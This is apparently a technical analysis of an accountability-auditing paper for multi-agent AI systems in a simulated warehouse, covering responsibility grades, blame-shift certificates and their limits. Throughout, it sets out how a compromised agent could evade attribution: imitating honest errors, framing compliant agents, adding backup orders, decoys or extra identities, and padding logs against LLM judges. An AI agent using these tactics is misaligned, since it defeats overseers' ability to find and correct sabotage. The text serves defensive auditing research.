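An attacker can exploit this gap by making only mistakes that an honest agent might make. A compromised routing agent could follow the whole procedure and still report 20 seconds when its best estimate was 30. The audit would find it involved but not culpable, the same verdict as for the honest agent.

A saboteur in the mathematics tests could also comply with the solvers' duty by making a plausible slip in its working and carrying the wrong figure through to its submitted answer. The second part of Theorem 4 assumes that a solver can produce consistent working for any chosen answer, and Du and Chen say that their language models meet this assumption. They do not discuss saboteurs who pretend to have made an honest error.

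Knowing the correct answer would not settle the matter, because it shows that the agent was wrong but not whether it meant to be. A result in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) helps to put a number on the difficulty. The paper considers an observer who must decide which of two memory factors caused some harmful behaviour, when both are equally likely beforehand. If the distance between the two patterns of evidence is at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

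probability of a wrong decision ≥ (1 − ε)/2

The same calculation applies when an auditor must decide between sabotage and honest error. If the saboteur imitates honest errors perfectly, ε is 0 and the auditor can do no better than chance. If ε is 0.2, the auditor would be wrong at least 40% of the time.

Repeated sabotage is easier to notice than a single act, which leaves no pattern. Suppose honest routing agents make a harmful error on 1% of their journeys, and one agent makes six such errors in 200 journeys, where two would be expected. An honest agent would have only about a 1.6% chance of making six or more. That would justify investigating the agent but not blaming it, since about one in 60 honest agents would have a record this bad by chance.

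Rules about procedure can make sabotage harder. If the routing agent must obtain a second agent's estimate and wait for the longer of the two, it cannot cause a near miss just by shortening its own estimate. It would have to recruit the second agent or break the rule, which the record would show. But the rule would slow the vehicles and give an attacker one more duty that it could provoke an honest agent into breaking.

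## Can an audit name whoever arranged the framing without blaming a harmless bystander?

An audit may find that a victim that followed the rules was "involved, not culpable", but that finding does not identify who made the victim's conduct decisive. Du and Chen add a second calculation, based on how each principal deviated from the policy declared for it (its reference standard). The idea of treating deviations from a plan as causes comes from earlier research on security protocols.

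### Departures from a protocol as causes

*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) uses the plot of the film *Flight* to separate breaking a rule from causing harm. A pilot breaks the rules by drinking and taking cocaine before a flight. The plane goes into a dive, but the cause is a faulty part that the maintenance staff had not replaced. The pilot might lose a licence, while the maintenance staff might go to prison for causing the crash.

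The main example is a stolen password. A user who connects to a server for the first time asks three notaries whether the server's public key is genuine, and accepts the key if most of them vouch for it. An adversary intercepts the connection and sends its own key. All three notaries falsely vouch for it, so the user sends the password to the adversary, who then logs in.

Two false notaries would have been enough, so the analysis returns three alternative causes, each made up of the adversary, the server, the user and a different pair of notaries. The user appears in all three despite having followed the protocol exactly. Datta and colleagues conclude that an honest party can be an actual cause of a violation without deserving blame for it. Audita similarly separates involvement from culpability.

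Each party's prescribed program is called its *norm*. *Programs as Actual Causes: A Building Block for Accountability* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the work, tests a suspected group by replacing every other party's actual program with its norm. If the violation still occurs, the group was enough to cause it. The norms must also meet a *necessity* condition, which requires that no violation could occur if every party followed its norm. Otherwise the norms would be an unreasonable standard for assigning blame.

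Datta and colleagues use the term "harmless deviant" for a party that departs from its norm and appears in the cause but has done nothing wrong. The server in the password example seems to be one. It departed from its norm by exchanging an extra message with another user, and it belongs to every cause because it granted the access, but the extra message had no bearing on the theft. They propose a test for removing harmless deviants from the list. The test never clears a party wrongly, but it can miss some harmless deviants.

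Later definitions still focus on the violation. In *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, a group is a cause if its deviations alone would have produced the same violation, and no smaller group's would have. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (2020) restates this definition and notes that other parties may deviate without influencing the violation.

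The fleet agent in the inevitability attack, which kept a second vehicle out of the corridor, is one of those other parties. A definition based on causes of the near miss therefore excludes it.

### Changing the outcome to be explained

Audita finds the fleet agent by asking about a different outcome. Instead of explaining the near miss, it explains why the victim was pivotal:

P = the near miss happened, and it would not have happened without the victim's message

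The fleet agent caused P but not the near miss. If it had sent the second vehicle into the corridor, the worker would have been in danger with or without the routing agent's message.

Du and Chen contrast this with *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), which studies harms that no single party could have prevented. Such a harm leaves a *responsibility gap*, and the paper looks for someone who could have prevented that gap. In one of its examples, factories dump a pollutant. If factory B refrained, factory C's choice would become decisive and C would be responsible if it dumped, so B could have prevented the gap. Audita instead looks for a party that created too much responsibility by making a compliant victim's choice decisive.

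### What counts as a deviation

A duty sets a limit, such as a top speed of 2 metres per second, and many courses of action stay within it. A reference standard instead picks out one course of action for each set of inputs, such as driving at 1.5 metres per second in an empty corridor. An agent that drives at 1.2 metres per second in that corridor deviates from the standard without breaking the duty.

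Du and Chen give two examples of a reference standard: the vendor's own agent running with a clean prompt, and a certified checking program. The operator can register the standard before the incident, or the investigator can declare it afterwards and disclose the choice. The auditor finds deviations by running the reference policy on the certified inputs the principal received and noting where its outputs differ from the principal's.

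Different standards produce different certificates, and Du and Chen treat each certificate as valid only relative to its standard. The choice of standard can therefore decide who escapes blame. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* gives the example of a hospital where a doctor can make an exceptional request for a patient's records either by signing it alone or by signing it and getting approval from the chief of medicine. The doctor and the chief collude, and the request goes through with both the signature and the approval. If the auditor may consider what would have happened had the doctor signed alone, the analysis clears the chief, because the doctor could have made the request without the chief's approval.

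The paper gives the natural response as "But that is not what happened!" To fix the problem, it considers only alternatives in which the trusted monitor handles the request as it actually did. Audita's rule that the reference policy must run on the actual inputs has a similar purpose, but it does not restrict which policy the investigator chooses.

### Building the certificate

Du and Chen call the result a *blame-shift certificate*. An auditor builds it in five steps:

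1. List every deviation from the reference standards.
2. Give each deviation a switch with two positions, actual conduct and reference conduct.
3. Replay the incident with different combinations of switches. With n deviations there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the search quickly becomes expensive.
4. After each replay, check whether the victim still has the degree of responsibility that it had in reality.
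5. Find a smallest set of switches whose reset brings that degree down.

Anyone can check the certificate by running two replays, one with the chosen switches in their actual positions and one with them reset. Each party receives a framing grade from the formula for ordinary causes, 1/(|X| + |W|), where X is now the set of switches reset and W the set held in their actual positions. Du and Chen leave the formula in this form, but it simplifies to 1/|X|. Resetting one switch never moves another, so none needs to be held in place, and W is empty in every minimal set.

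Theorem 2 guarantees that a certificate exists under certain conditions. The victim must have complied with its duties, and all its messages must verify. The deviations must also have raised the lower end of its range of responsibility above what it would have been if everyone had followed the reference standards. The proof is short:

1. With everything else fixed, the victim's degree of responsibility depends only on the switches.
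2. With every switch in its actual position, the degree is at the raised level. With every switch reset, it is below that level.
3. Resetting all the switches is therefore one way to remove the raise.
4. There are finitely many switches, so the auditor can discard unnecessary ones until no smaller set works. At least one must remain, because resetting nothing changes nothing.

Because of the inevitability attack, the theorem cannot also guarantee that the deviation lies on the path to the harm or helped cause it.

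#### The certificate for the inevitability attack

Two parties deviated in the warehouse version of this attack. The fleet agent kept the second vehicle away, and the speed agent broke the speed limit. Suppose that no vehicle endangers the worker at a normal speed. The four combinations are then:

| Fleet agent | Speed agent | Near miss? | Routing agent pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the second vehicle away (actual) | Excess speed (actual) | Yes | Yes |
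| Sends it in (reference) | Excess speed (actual) | Yes | No |
| Keeps it away (actual) | Normal speed (reference) | No | No |
| Sends it in (reference) | Normal speed (reference) | No | No |

Resetting the fleet agent's switch is enough to stop the routing agent from being pivotal, as the second row shows. The fleet agent's framing grade is therefore 1/(1 + 0) = 1, although its degree of responsibility for the near miss is 0.

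The speed agent also gets a framing grade of 1 in the third row, because without the excess speed there would have been no near miss for anyone to be pivotal to. Du and Chen define the deviations in Theorem 2 as those of a coalition, but an auditor doesn't know in advance who belongs to one. An auditor who includes everyone's deviations will name both agents, even if they have never been in contact. The grades show whose conduct made the routing agent pivotal, but not whether anyone planned it.

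#### What the replay needs

A switch left in its actual position represents the agent's real policy, because the agent may behave differently once someone else's switch has moved. The investigator may not have that policy. Datta and colleagues raise the same problem for malicious programs and leave it open. The simulator Du and Chen use relies on citations instead, so a false citation could distort the certificate as well as the ordinary grades.

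The guarantee is also weaker when someone has damaged the record. Du and Chen show that their results still hold against an attacker who both frames a victim and edits the log, but they compute the certificate from the unedited record. An auditor who has only the damaged copy may not be able to compute it. If the fleet agent's command is gone, the auditor can tell from the seal that the fleet agent wrote a message that is now missing, but not whether that message was a deviation.

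### A supervisor with a good reason

An attacker can now target the certificate by trying to make someone else's harmless deviation look like the act that framed the victim. Du and Chen built such an attack, and its steps in the warehouse would be as follows.

1. The routing agent sends a vehicle along a permitted route that will cross the corridor after a worker has passed.
2. The speed agent drives a different vehicle past the worker above the speed limit. Suppose it stays just outside half a metre, so the alarm condition is not yet true.
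3. The supervisor halts the routing agent's vehicle and cites the speeding vehicle as its reason.
4. When the danger seems to be over, the supervisor lets the halted vehicle continue at the permitted speed.
5. The delay brings the vehicle into the corridor just as the worker walks back, and the two come within half a metre of each other.

The routing agent is pivotal, because without its message no vehicle would have met the worker. The supervisor deviated, because its declared plan did not include a halt. The speed agent deviated too.

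| Speed agent | Supervisor | What happens | Routing agent pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds past the worker (actual) | Halts the vehicle, then resumes (actual) | The delayed vehicle meets the returning worker | Yes |
| Speeds past the worker (actual) | Follows the plan (reference) | The vehicle crosses before the worker returns | No |
| Normal speed (reference) | Halts only if there is a hazard (actual) | There is nothing to halt for, so the vehicle is on time | No |
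| Normal speed (reference) | Follows the plan (reference) | The vehicle is on time | No |

Resetting either switch stops the routing agent from being pivotal. The speed agent and the supervisor therefore each get a framing grade of 1, although one created the danger and the other responded to it sensibly. Du and Chen report grading the supervisor as involved in every incident they kept. The table and the grades of 1 are calculated from their definitions.

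A halt is easy to overlook as a cause because its purpose is to prevent harm. Du and Chen report that their first screening discarded every halt command because of its type, so it assigned too little responsibility in incidents where a halt led to harm by changing when a vehicle arrived.

The supervisor's grade also depends on using the declared plan as the reference standard, and a fixed plan is a poor standard for a principal whose job is to respond to the unexpected. Du and Chen ran the supervisor's certified policy on the recorded sensor reports, and it also ordered the halt in every incident they kept. If they had used this policy as the standard, the halt would not have counted as a deviation. The supervisor might then have dropped out of the certificate, unless the policy would have resumed the journey differently.

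### Why the supervisor is not culpable at any level

Du and Chen protect the supervisor by again requiring a breach of duty. They find a principal culpable of framing only if it has a positive framing grade and the deviation that earned the grade broke one of its duties. The supervisor had the authority to halt the vehicle and resumed at the permitted speed, so its deviation broke no duty. The speed agent's deviation broke the speed limit.

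This requirement is stricter than the one for ordinary culpability, where the breach need not be connected to the harm. If a supervisor's halt helped to produce the near miss, and the supervisor had also failed to file an unrelated report, it could be culpable of the near miss but not of framing.

An attacker might try to go one level higher. At the first level, the auditor explains why the victim was pivotal. At the second, the auditor explains why the supervisor's halt was pivotal to that, and there could be a third level above it. Theorem 5 covers all of these levels. It has two parts:

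- If the outcome being explained differs between everyone's actual conduct and everyone's reference conduct, a certificate exists, and every deviation it grades belongs to the principal that signed it.
- If an audit finds a principal culpable of framing at any level, that principal's own certified conduct broke a duty.

The first part uses the same reasoning as Theorem 2. Du and Chen argue the second part by induction. At the first level, the finding requires a breach that an auditor can check from the principal's own messages and inputs. Moving up a level changes the outcome being explained, but every switch still represents conduct that its owner signed, and the test for a breach stays the same. A principal with no deviations has no switch, so it cannot receive a framing grade at any level. If a principal has deviations but they all comply with its duties, it can be involved at any level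 but never culpable.

The supervisor's case shows why the breach test has to do this work. The second-level outcome is

Q = the routing agent was pivotal, and would not have been without the supervisor's deviation

Resetting either the speed agent's switch or the supervisor's makes Q false, because the routing agent is then no longer pivotal. The speed agent and the supervisor both get a grade of 1 again. Moving up a level did not separate the attacker from the bystander, and on this reading of the definitions a third level would not either. *Audita* does not include this calculation.

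### The test on 330 incidents

Du and Chen ran the supervisor attack in their simulated facility. In all 330 incidents, the audit identified the true attacker and did not blame the supervisor for the framing.

Theorem 5 already implied that the supervisor would not be convicted, since it complied with its duties in every incident. Identifying the attacker is slightly more informative, because the theorem guarantees that the certificate will grade at least one deviation, but not that the attacker will be among the culpable. However, the attacker in this test always broke the speed limit, so the breach requirement could always distinguish it from the supervisor. The test did not include a framer that stayed within its duties.

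The 330 incidents were also selected from a larger set. Du and Chen call them "kept" draws and do not state how many they discarded. The result therefore does not show how often an attacker could cause this sequence, which depends on the timing of a halt, a restart and a worker's return.

### A framer that breaks no duty

This objection follows from the definitions and does not come from Du and Chen. The protection that clears the supervisor also clears a framer whose deviation complies with its duties. The fleet agent in the inevitability attack seems to be such a framer, because Du and Chen describe its command as innocuous and mention no duty that it broke. Applying their definitions to that attack gives these findings:

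| Principal | Framing grade | Did the deviation break a duty? | Finding on framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet agent, which arranged the framing | 1 | No | Involved, not culpable |
| Speed agent, which broke the limit | 1 | Yes | Culpable |
| Routing agent, the victim | None | No deviation | No finding |

Suppose the speed agent was only careless and knew nothing about the fleet agent's plan. The audit would then find it culpable of framing, while the fleet agent, which planned the framing, would receive the same finding as the blameless supervisor. The speed agent deserves blame for speeding, but "culpable framing" wrongly suggests that it intended the framing. Anyone who publishes these findings should explain that the term does not imply intent.

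The certificate's structure is the same for the fleet agent and the supervisor. In each table, the victim is pivotal only when both switches are in their actual positions, and one of the two deviations complies with every duty. Any rule that uses only the switches and the duties must therefore treat the two agents alike.

Keeping the vehicle away might even have been right. *Higher-Order Responsibility* faults factory B in its pollution example for not refraining, which would have made factory C's choice decisive. The fleet agent did something very similar when it withdrew its own contribution and made the routing agent's choice decisive, yet the framing analysis lists it as a framer for doing so. Finding every party that withdraws culpable would discourage agents from making a corridor safer.

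The best reply is that the certificate still gives investigators a lead, which they can follow up with a check Du and Chen already ran on the supervisor. They can run each agent's certified policy on the inputs it received and see whether the policy produces the deviation. Under its policy, the supervisor would have ordered the halt. Under its declared policy, the fleet agent would have sent the second vehicle into the corridor, so its recorded inputs don't explain why it did otherwise.

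An operator could turn this check into a duty. An agent that departs from its plan would have to cite the messages that justify the departure, and a computer would test whether the agent's certified policy would also have departed given those messages. The duty depends only on the agent's own messages and inputs, so Theorem 1 would still apply. The supervisor would comply with the duty, and the fleet agent would breach it.

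The duty could put a human supervisor in breach for being careful, because someone who halted a vehicle when something looked wrong might have no message to cite. The operator could exempt halts, but keeping a vehicle out of a corridor is close to a halt, so the fleet agent might qualify for the exemption too. An attacker that controlled a sensor could also send the fleet agent a false report of an obstacle. The fleet agent's departure would then appear justified, and investigators would have to examine the sensor.

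### A reference standard that permits the attack

A second objection, also absent from *Audita*, is that an attacker's declared policy may already include the harmful behaviour. Suppose the speed agent's vendor registers as the reference standard the policy from the conditioning attack, in which a stock count triggers an order for 2 metres per second.

The auditor finds no difference between the agent's conduct and the standard, so the list of deviations is empty and there are no switches to reset. Theorem 2 does not apply either, because the inventory agent's degree of responsibility is 1 under both the actual and the reference conduct. The audit would report that the inventory agent was involved but would have no certificate to explain why.

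The vendor might not need to write the condition down. If the reference standard is the vendor's own agent with a clean prompt, the comparison can reveal prompt tampering but not a condition the model acquired in training, because the reference agent has the same model.

Du and Chen offer a partial answer by requiring the reference policy to comply with the registered duties. If a duty limits the speed in the corridor to less than 2 metres per second, the vendor's policy is not eligible. The auditor can discover this by running the policy on just the inputs from this incident, since the reference agent will itself order the illegal speed. The answer fails if no duty limits the speed, and in that case the speed agent would also not be found culpable for the near miss.

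A better reply is the necessity condition from Datta and colleagues, which requires that no violation can occur when everyone follows the norms. An auditor can apply a limited version with a single replay in which every principal follows its reference standard. In the conditioning attack, the near miss happens again in that replay, so the set of standards is unreasonable and the auditor should not accept the empty list of deviations as a finding.

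A failed check does not show which standard is at fault. One standard requires the inventory agent to send a stock count, the other requires the speed agent to speed up when it receives one, and changing either would prevent the near miss. People would probably agree that stock counts should not affect speed, but that judgement does not come from the replay. A single replay also tests only one set of inputs, whereas the full condition covers every possible run, and testing a language model cannot cover them all.

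The condition could also reject a standard that the auditor needs. In the inevitability attack, the certificate relies on a reference policy that sends the second vehicle into the corridor. If that vehicle would have endangered the worker even at a normal speed, a near miss would occur when everyone followed the standards, and the condition would reject those standards. The auditor would then lose the comparison that identifies the fleet agent. Treating a failed check as a warning that needs an explanation seems more sensible than automatically discarding the certificate.

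The auditor could replace the vendor's standard with an independent supplier's certified program that ignores stock counts. The speed agent's conduct would then count as a deviation, and the certificate would identify it. But the vendor could object that the auditor chose the standard after the incident to get this result. Publishing the findings under both standards would at least let readers see how much the findings depend on that choice.

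## Can an attacker hide among decoy deviations?

An attacker cannot easily remove its own deviation from a certified record, so it may try to hide that deviation among decoys. It could pad the log with messages unrelated to the harm. It could add *inert* deviations, which depart from a reference standard but do not affect the outcome under investigation. Or it could add *active* deviations, which do affect the outcome, such as a backup for its own harmful order.

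Irrelevant messages and inert deviations don't affect Audita's grades. Active deviations can lower the attacker's grade, and even inert ones can make the analysis too slow to finish.

### Making the log longer

Du and Chen flooded the log with commands from an innocent principal that had no effect on the harm. They measured how the blame each method placed on that principal changed with the size of the flood. The slope was 0.000 for Audita and every competing method, and they conclude that adding volume does not help an attacker.

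For Audita, this result follows from the design. A command with no path to the harm fails the first screening, so it never becomes a candidate, however many copies there are. The rivals have no such screening, so their result is more informative. But the test measured only the blame on the flooded principal. A judge that named the wrong agent at every level of flooding, or that lost track of the decisive step, would also have a slope of 0.

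Other research suggests that log length does affect methods that read the log directly. The judge formats that Zhang and colleagues tested were less accurate on longer logs, and accuracy fell faster for identifying the step at fault than for identifying the agent.

Newer models have a similar weakness. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Sonnet 4 read raw logs and found the exact step in only 10.8% of the failures that began at step 5 or later. When it was given a graph of how the steps influenced each other, it found the exact step in 40.5%. Opus 5 showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. When Sonnet 4 chose the wrong step in a raw log, it still named the right agent 76% of the time, so a longer log may hide an attacker's actions more effectively than the attacker's identity.

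Specialised methods have mixed results on long logs:

- The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) stays relatively accurate on the step across six levels of length, but it names the right agent less often on some of the longer logs.
- *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) reports the best accuracy on logs of moderate complexity, with lower accuracy on both the simplest and the most complex.
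- Xia and colleagues found no steady decline for AgentLocate on automatically generated logs. However, those logs never exceed ten steps, so they are a weak test of length.

None of these experiments padded a log on purpose. Long logs often come from harder tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the decline. A better test would add irrelevant messages to the same failed run and check whether the method still found the right agent and step.

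An attacker could also tailor the padding to the judge. A judge that reads the log step by step stops at the first step that looks like a mistake, so a harmless slip near the start could end the search before the judge reaches the attacker's order. This is an inference from how this reading method works, and nobody seems to have tested it.

#### Padding with citations

An attacker can get innocent messages past Audita's first screening by citing them, a weakness the flooding test did not cover. Suppose the compromised speed agent cites routine messages from thirty innocent agents in its harmful order. When the simulator removes any one of those messages, it also removes the order, so each of the thirty agents would get a degree of responsibility of 1.

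Replaying the speed agent's actual program could expose the false citations, but the auditor would have thirty more candidates to examine, and the work rises steeply with each one. This attack follows from Du and Chen's definitions, but they do not discuss it.

### Deviations that change nothing

An inert deviation still appears on the list the auditor uses to build a blame-shift certificate, the minimal set of deviations that, when reset, stop the victim from being pivotal. Du and Chen state in Proposition 4 that adding inert deviations does not change anyone's grade or whether a certificate exists.

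Here, a deviation is "inert" if moving its switch never changes the result, whatever the positions of the other switches. To see why the proposition holds, take the conditioning attack, in which the speed agent orders a dangerous speed whenever a stock count arrives. The inventory agent is the victim. Now add two decoy deviations, in which a lighting agent dims the lamps in an empty bay and a cleaning agent sweeps two distant aisles in the wrong order.

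With three switches, there are seven possible sets to reset:

| Deviations reset | Inventory agent still pivotal? | Minimal set? |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Yes | No |
| Cleaning | Yes | No |
| Lighting and cleaning | Yes | No |
| Speed | No | Yes |
| Speed and lighting | No | No, speed alone is enough |
| Speed and cleaning | No | No, speed alone is enough |
| All three | No | No, speed alone is enough |

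The only minimal set contains just the speed agent's deviation. The speed agent's framing grade is therefore 1, as it would be without the decoys, and the other two agents get 0.

The general proof works the same way. If a set of resets that stops the victim from being pivotal includes an inert deviation, moving that switch back to its actual position changes nothing. The smaller set also works, so the original set was not minimal. Every minimal set therefore leaves out all inert deviations. The number of decoys doesn't affect the minimal sets or the grades, which depend only on those sets.

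Du and Chen report that padding the analysis with inert decoys changed no grade in their tests, as the proof requires.

A deviation that makes no difference when the auditor resets it alone is still not "inert" if it matters once another deviation has also been reset. Backups behave this way, so Proposition 4 does not protect the grades from them.

### Lowering a grade with a backup

In the inevitability attack, the fleet agent made the routing agent pivotal by keeping a second vehicle out of the corridor. Suppose a charging agent also deviated from its plan by calling the same vehicle in to charge. Either deviation alone would have kept the vehicle away.

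If the auditor resets only the fleet agent's deviation or only the charging agent's, the second vehicle is still at the charger and the routing agent is still pivotal. The auditor has to reset both to change this, so they form a minimal set of two, and each agent's framing grade is 1/2. Without the charging agent, the fleet agent's grade would have been 1.

With k deviations of this kind, each gets 1/k. The speed agent's framing grade stays at 1 because resetting its excess speed is still enough on its own. A careless speed agent could therefore have a higher framing grade than the two agents that arranged the framing.

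Backups lower the ordinary degree of responsibility in the same way, as with the duplicate speed commands. Chockler and Halpern suggest using this property to measure fault tolerance, since no component of a reliable system should have a high degree of responsibility for a failure. Sabotage with several backups is reliable in the same sense, and each saboteur has a low degree of responsibility.

Du and Chen summarise Proposition 4 as "Dilution is not free". They argue that any deviation that changes a grade is signed conduct, so the auditor can identify who signed it and check it against that agent's duties. But the consequences for the attacker may be small. A finding of culpable framing requires a breach, and calling a vehicle in to charge may not break any rule. The charging agent would then be involved but not culpable, even though it had halved the fleet agent's grade.

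### Several orders from the same principal

An attacker may be able to lower its grade without an accomplice. The analysis below applies the formulas to cases that Du and Chen do not discuss.

Splitting one command into several messages does not lower a principal's grade if the messages are jointly necessary, such as three that separately set a speed, a start time and a duration. The proof does not cover other ways of splitting a command.

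Now suppose the speed agent sends three complete orders through separate channels, and any one of them is enough to cause the near miss. All three have to change before the worker is safe, so the only minimal cause has three members. The speed agent's grade therefore falls from 1 to 1/3, even though it acted alone and did at least as much to cause the harm as before.

The first screening might discard a repeated order that had no effect of its own, but it does not discard all duplicates. In the tests, two speed-up commands from different principals, each sufficient on its own, both pass it.

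The effect is worse in the conditioning attack. If all three of the speed agent's orders depend on the stock count, removing the count removes all three orders. The inventory agent's degree is therefore 1, while the speed agent's is 1/3, so ranking the parties by degree would put the victim above the attacker.

An auditor could repair this by counting principals instead of messages:

repaired grade = 1 / (number of principals whose messages are in X or W)

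As before, X is the set of events changed and W is the set held fixed. Each principal gets its highest value over all the minimal causes. The speed agent's three orders count once, so its grade returns to 1. If two agents each send three sufficient orders, the original formula gives each agent 1/6, but the repaired one gives 1/2, the same as if each had sent a single order.

### One attacker with several identities

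The repair fails if an attacker acts under several names. A vendor that runs three agents with three keys could have each send a sufficient order. Each agent would then get 1/3 of the blame under the repaired formula. Assuming that nobody steals a key does not prevent this, because the vendor owns all three.

Economists and computer scientists call this *false-name manipulation* and have studied it mainly where people want a larger share rather than a smaller one. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider people who supply training data and are paid according to its Shapley value. Suppose the data from providers A and B is worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each receives 1/2. If A splits its data between two accounts, and the data is still worthless unless all of it is present, there are three necessary contributors.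 Each receives 1/3, so A's total rises to 2/3.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can always give every reported identity its exact Shapley value and also prevent a provider from gaining by splitting.

Copying can have the same effect as splitting. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) considers cases where a copy adds nothing new and each contribution is worth less as the group grows. In those cases, a player's total payment under the Shapley value rises with every copy it submits.

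#### When a smaller share is better

A saboteur wants less blame, so extra identities could work against it if an auditor adds up the Shapley values of all the identities the saboteur controls. The table shows results for several incidents, calculated here with the standard formulas rather than taken from the sources.

| Incident | Attacker's identities | Attacker's total Shapley value | Degree of each identity |
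|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker is the sole cause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The attacker is the sole cause | 2, either sufficient | 1 | 1/2 |
| The attacker or another agent is sufficient | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The attacker or another agent is sufficient | 2, either sufficient | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The harm requires both the attacker and a victim | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The harm requires both the attacker and a victim | 2, either sufficient | 1/3 | 1/2 |

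In the first two incidents, adding an identity halves the degree or cuts it by a third, but the total Shapley value stays the same or rises. An auditor who knew that one party controlled both identities could therefore use that total to reveal the trick.

The last incident has the structure of the conditioning attack, and here the extra identity lowers both numbers. The victim completes the harm in every order except the third of orders in which it comes first, so its Shapley value is 2/3 and the attacker's total is 1/3. With k sufficient identities, the attacker's total falls to 1/(k + 1). Neither measure is safe when an attacker combines backups with framing.

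A method that discourages splitting into several identities in a data market, because splitting lowers the provider's total, can encourage a saboteur to split when the total represents blame. One such method is the *raw Banzhaf value*, which averages a player's effect over all combinations of the other players, instead of all orders. In the example with providers A and B, the formula from Burnat and Davidson implies that splitting into three identities would reduce A's total from 1/2 to 3/8.

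Research on voting does not settle how far an attacker could reduce its share of the blame. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives upper and lower limits on how much a voter's power changes when it splits its votes among several identities. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that large voters cannot, by splitting, raise their combined Shapley–Shubik power (the Shapley value applied to voting) above twice their share of the votes. It only conjectures a limit on how far that power can fall, which is the limit that matters for blame. These results also concern dividing a fixed number of votes, whereas an attacker that sends a backup order adds something new.

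#### Linking the identities

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping identities when evidence suggests they are one source, then calculating values for the groups. In their tests on synthetic data, duplicate and near-duplicate attacks raised a provider's payment to 1.74 times the honest amount under the ordinary Shapley value. With grouping, the payment was 0.96 times the honest amount.

They detect copies by how similar the data is. If a provider divides its data without overlap, the auditor cannot detect this from similarity and needs other evidence, such as account records or patterns of behaviour.

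Similar orders would be weak evidence of sabotage, because two honest agents may send the same order for their own reasons. Grouping them would raise each one's grade from 1/2 to 1. A warehouse auditor would need evidence about who controls each key. The operator could require companies to declare which keys they control before it registers them, then count companies instead of principals. Two companies that colluded in secret would still appear independent, and each would get a grade of 1/2.

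Charging for each key would not help much, because an attacker who pays for just one extra identity can reduce the grade from 1 to 1/2, which is half of the greatest possible reduction.

### Why dilution does not remove a finding of involvement

Adding backups can lower an attacker's degree of responsibility, but never to 0. Chockler and Halpern note that an event is a cause exactly when its degree of responsibility is positive. Audita requires only a positive degree and a breach for culpability, so a speed agent that breaks the limit is culpable even if it has ten accomplices.

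Du and Chen's proof that Audita's causes match those found by the legal test for duplicate causes supports this for incidents where adding an event can never prevent the harm. Under that test, a message is a cause if it belongs to a minimal group of events that was sufficient for the harm. Adding a backup creates new sufficient groups, but each contains the backup, so none can be part of an original group. The original groups therefore stay minimal, and the attacker's order, which belongs to one of them, is still a cause. This last step is an inference from their result.

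The risk therefore comes from how readers use the grades. If an insurer ignored every party with a degree below 0.2, six duplicate orders would clear everyone who sent them, because each would get 1/6, or about 0.17. Dividing damages in proportion to the grades would also favour the attacker in the conditioning attack, because the victim's degree stays at 1.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives another reason not to treat the degree as a share. In its example, players 1 and 3 form one responsible group, and players 2 and 3 form another. All three get a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups. The paper proposes a value based on Shapley's method that accounts for every such group.

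### The cost of the search

Du and Chen found that each additional interacting candidate roughly doubles the time Audita takes to analyse an incident. The last two rows are extrapolated from their measurements, assuming the doubling continues.

| Candidates | Time for one analysis |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 seconds |
| 8 | 0.92 seconds |
| 12 | 15.0 seconds |
| 14 | 62.1 seconds |
| 24 (arithmetic) | About 18 hours |
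| 30 (arithmetic) | About 47 days |

The result was exact at every size tested, so computing time is the only limit that appeared in the test. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more candidates in the same time.

For the ordinary degrees, the first screening keeps most irrelevant messages out of the search, but an auditor cannot use it for the certificate. In the inevitability attack, the fleet agent's deviation was not on any path to the near miss, so an auditor who discarded such deviations would lose the one that identifies the framer.

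Inert decoys can slow down the search for a certificate, although by Proposition 4 they cannot change its result. Ten decoys would multiply the number of combinations by 1,024, and the auditor may not have the resources to finish the search.

The timings come from the simulated facility and imply about 4 milliseconds per combination at 14 candidates. Replaying a language model is likely to take much longer. An exact replay also has to run alone on its server, because running several at once changes how the arithmetic rounds and can alter the output. An auditor who wanted faster results would need more servers.

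### Discarding decoys one at a time

The auditor can remove inert decoys without trying every combination. The idea comes from *delta debugging*, a method programmers use to find which part of a large input makes a program fail. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* defines the goal as a set of circumstances where removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

Applied to a certificate, a simple version has three steps:

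1. Reset every deviation. The victim is no longer pivotal.
2. Restore one deviation to the actual conduct and replay the incident. If the victim is still not pivotal, leave that deviation restored. If the victim becomes pivotal again, reset it.
3. Repeat the second step for each of the other deviations.

The procedure ends with a set of deviations whose reset is enough to stop the victim from being pivotal. This set never includes an inert decoy, because restoring one never changes the result. With n deviations, the procedure takes n tests after the initial reset. To check whether the victim's degree is 1, each test needs a run of the incident as it stands and further runs without the victim's messages.

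In the earlier example, the auditor would restore the lighting agent's deviation, find no change and leave it restored. The same would happen with the cleaning agent's deviation. In the third test, restoring the speed agent's deviation would make the inventory agent pivotal again, so the auditor would reset that deviation and identify the speed agent.

The full algorithm, *ddmin*, can be faster because it tests deviations in groups. It first splits the list in half and, if no test succeeds, tries smaller parts (*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, 2025). If only one of 30 deviations is real, repeated halving would find it in about ten tests.

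In the worst case, ddmin needs n² + 3n tests, according to *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022). That is 990 tests for 30 deviations, compared with more than a billion combinations for an exhaustive search. The algorithm guarantees a *1-minimal* set, from which no single member can be removed.

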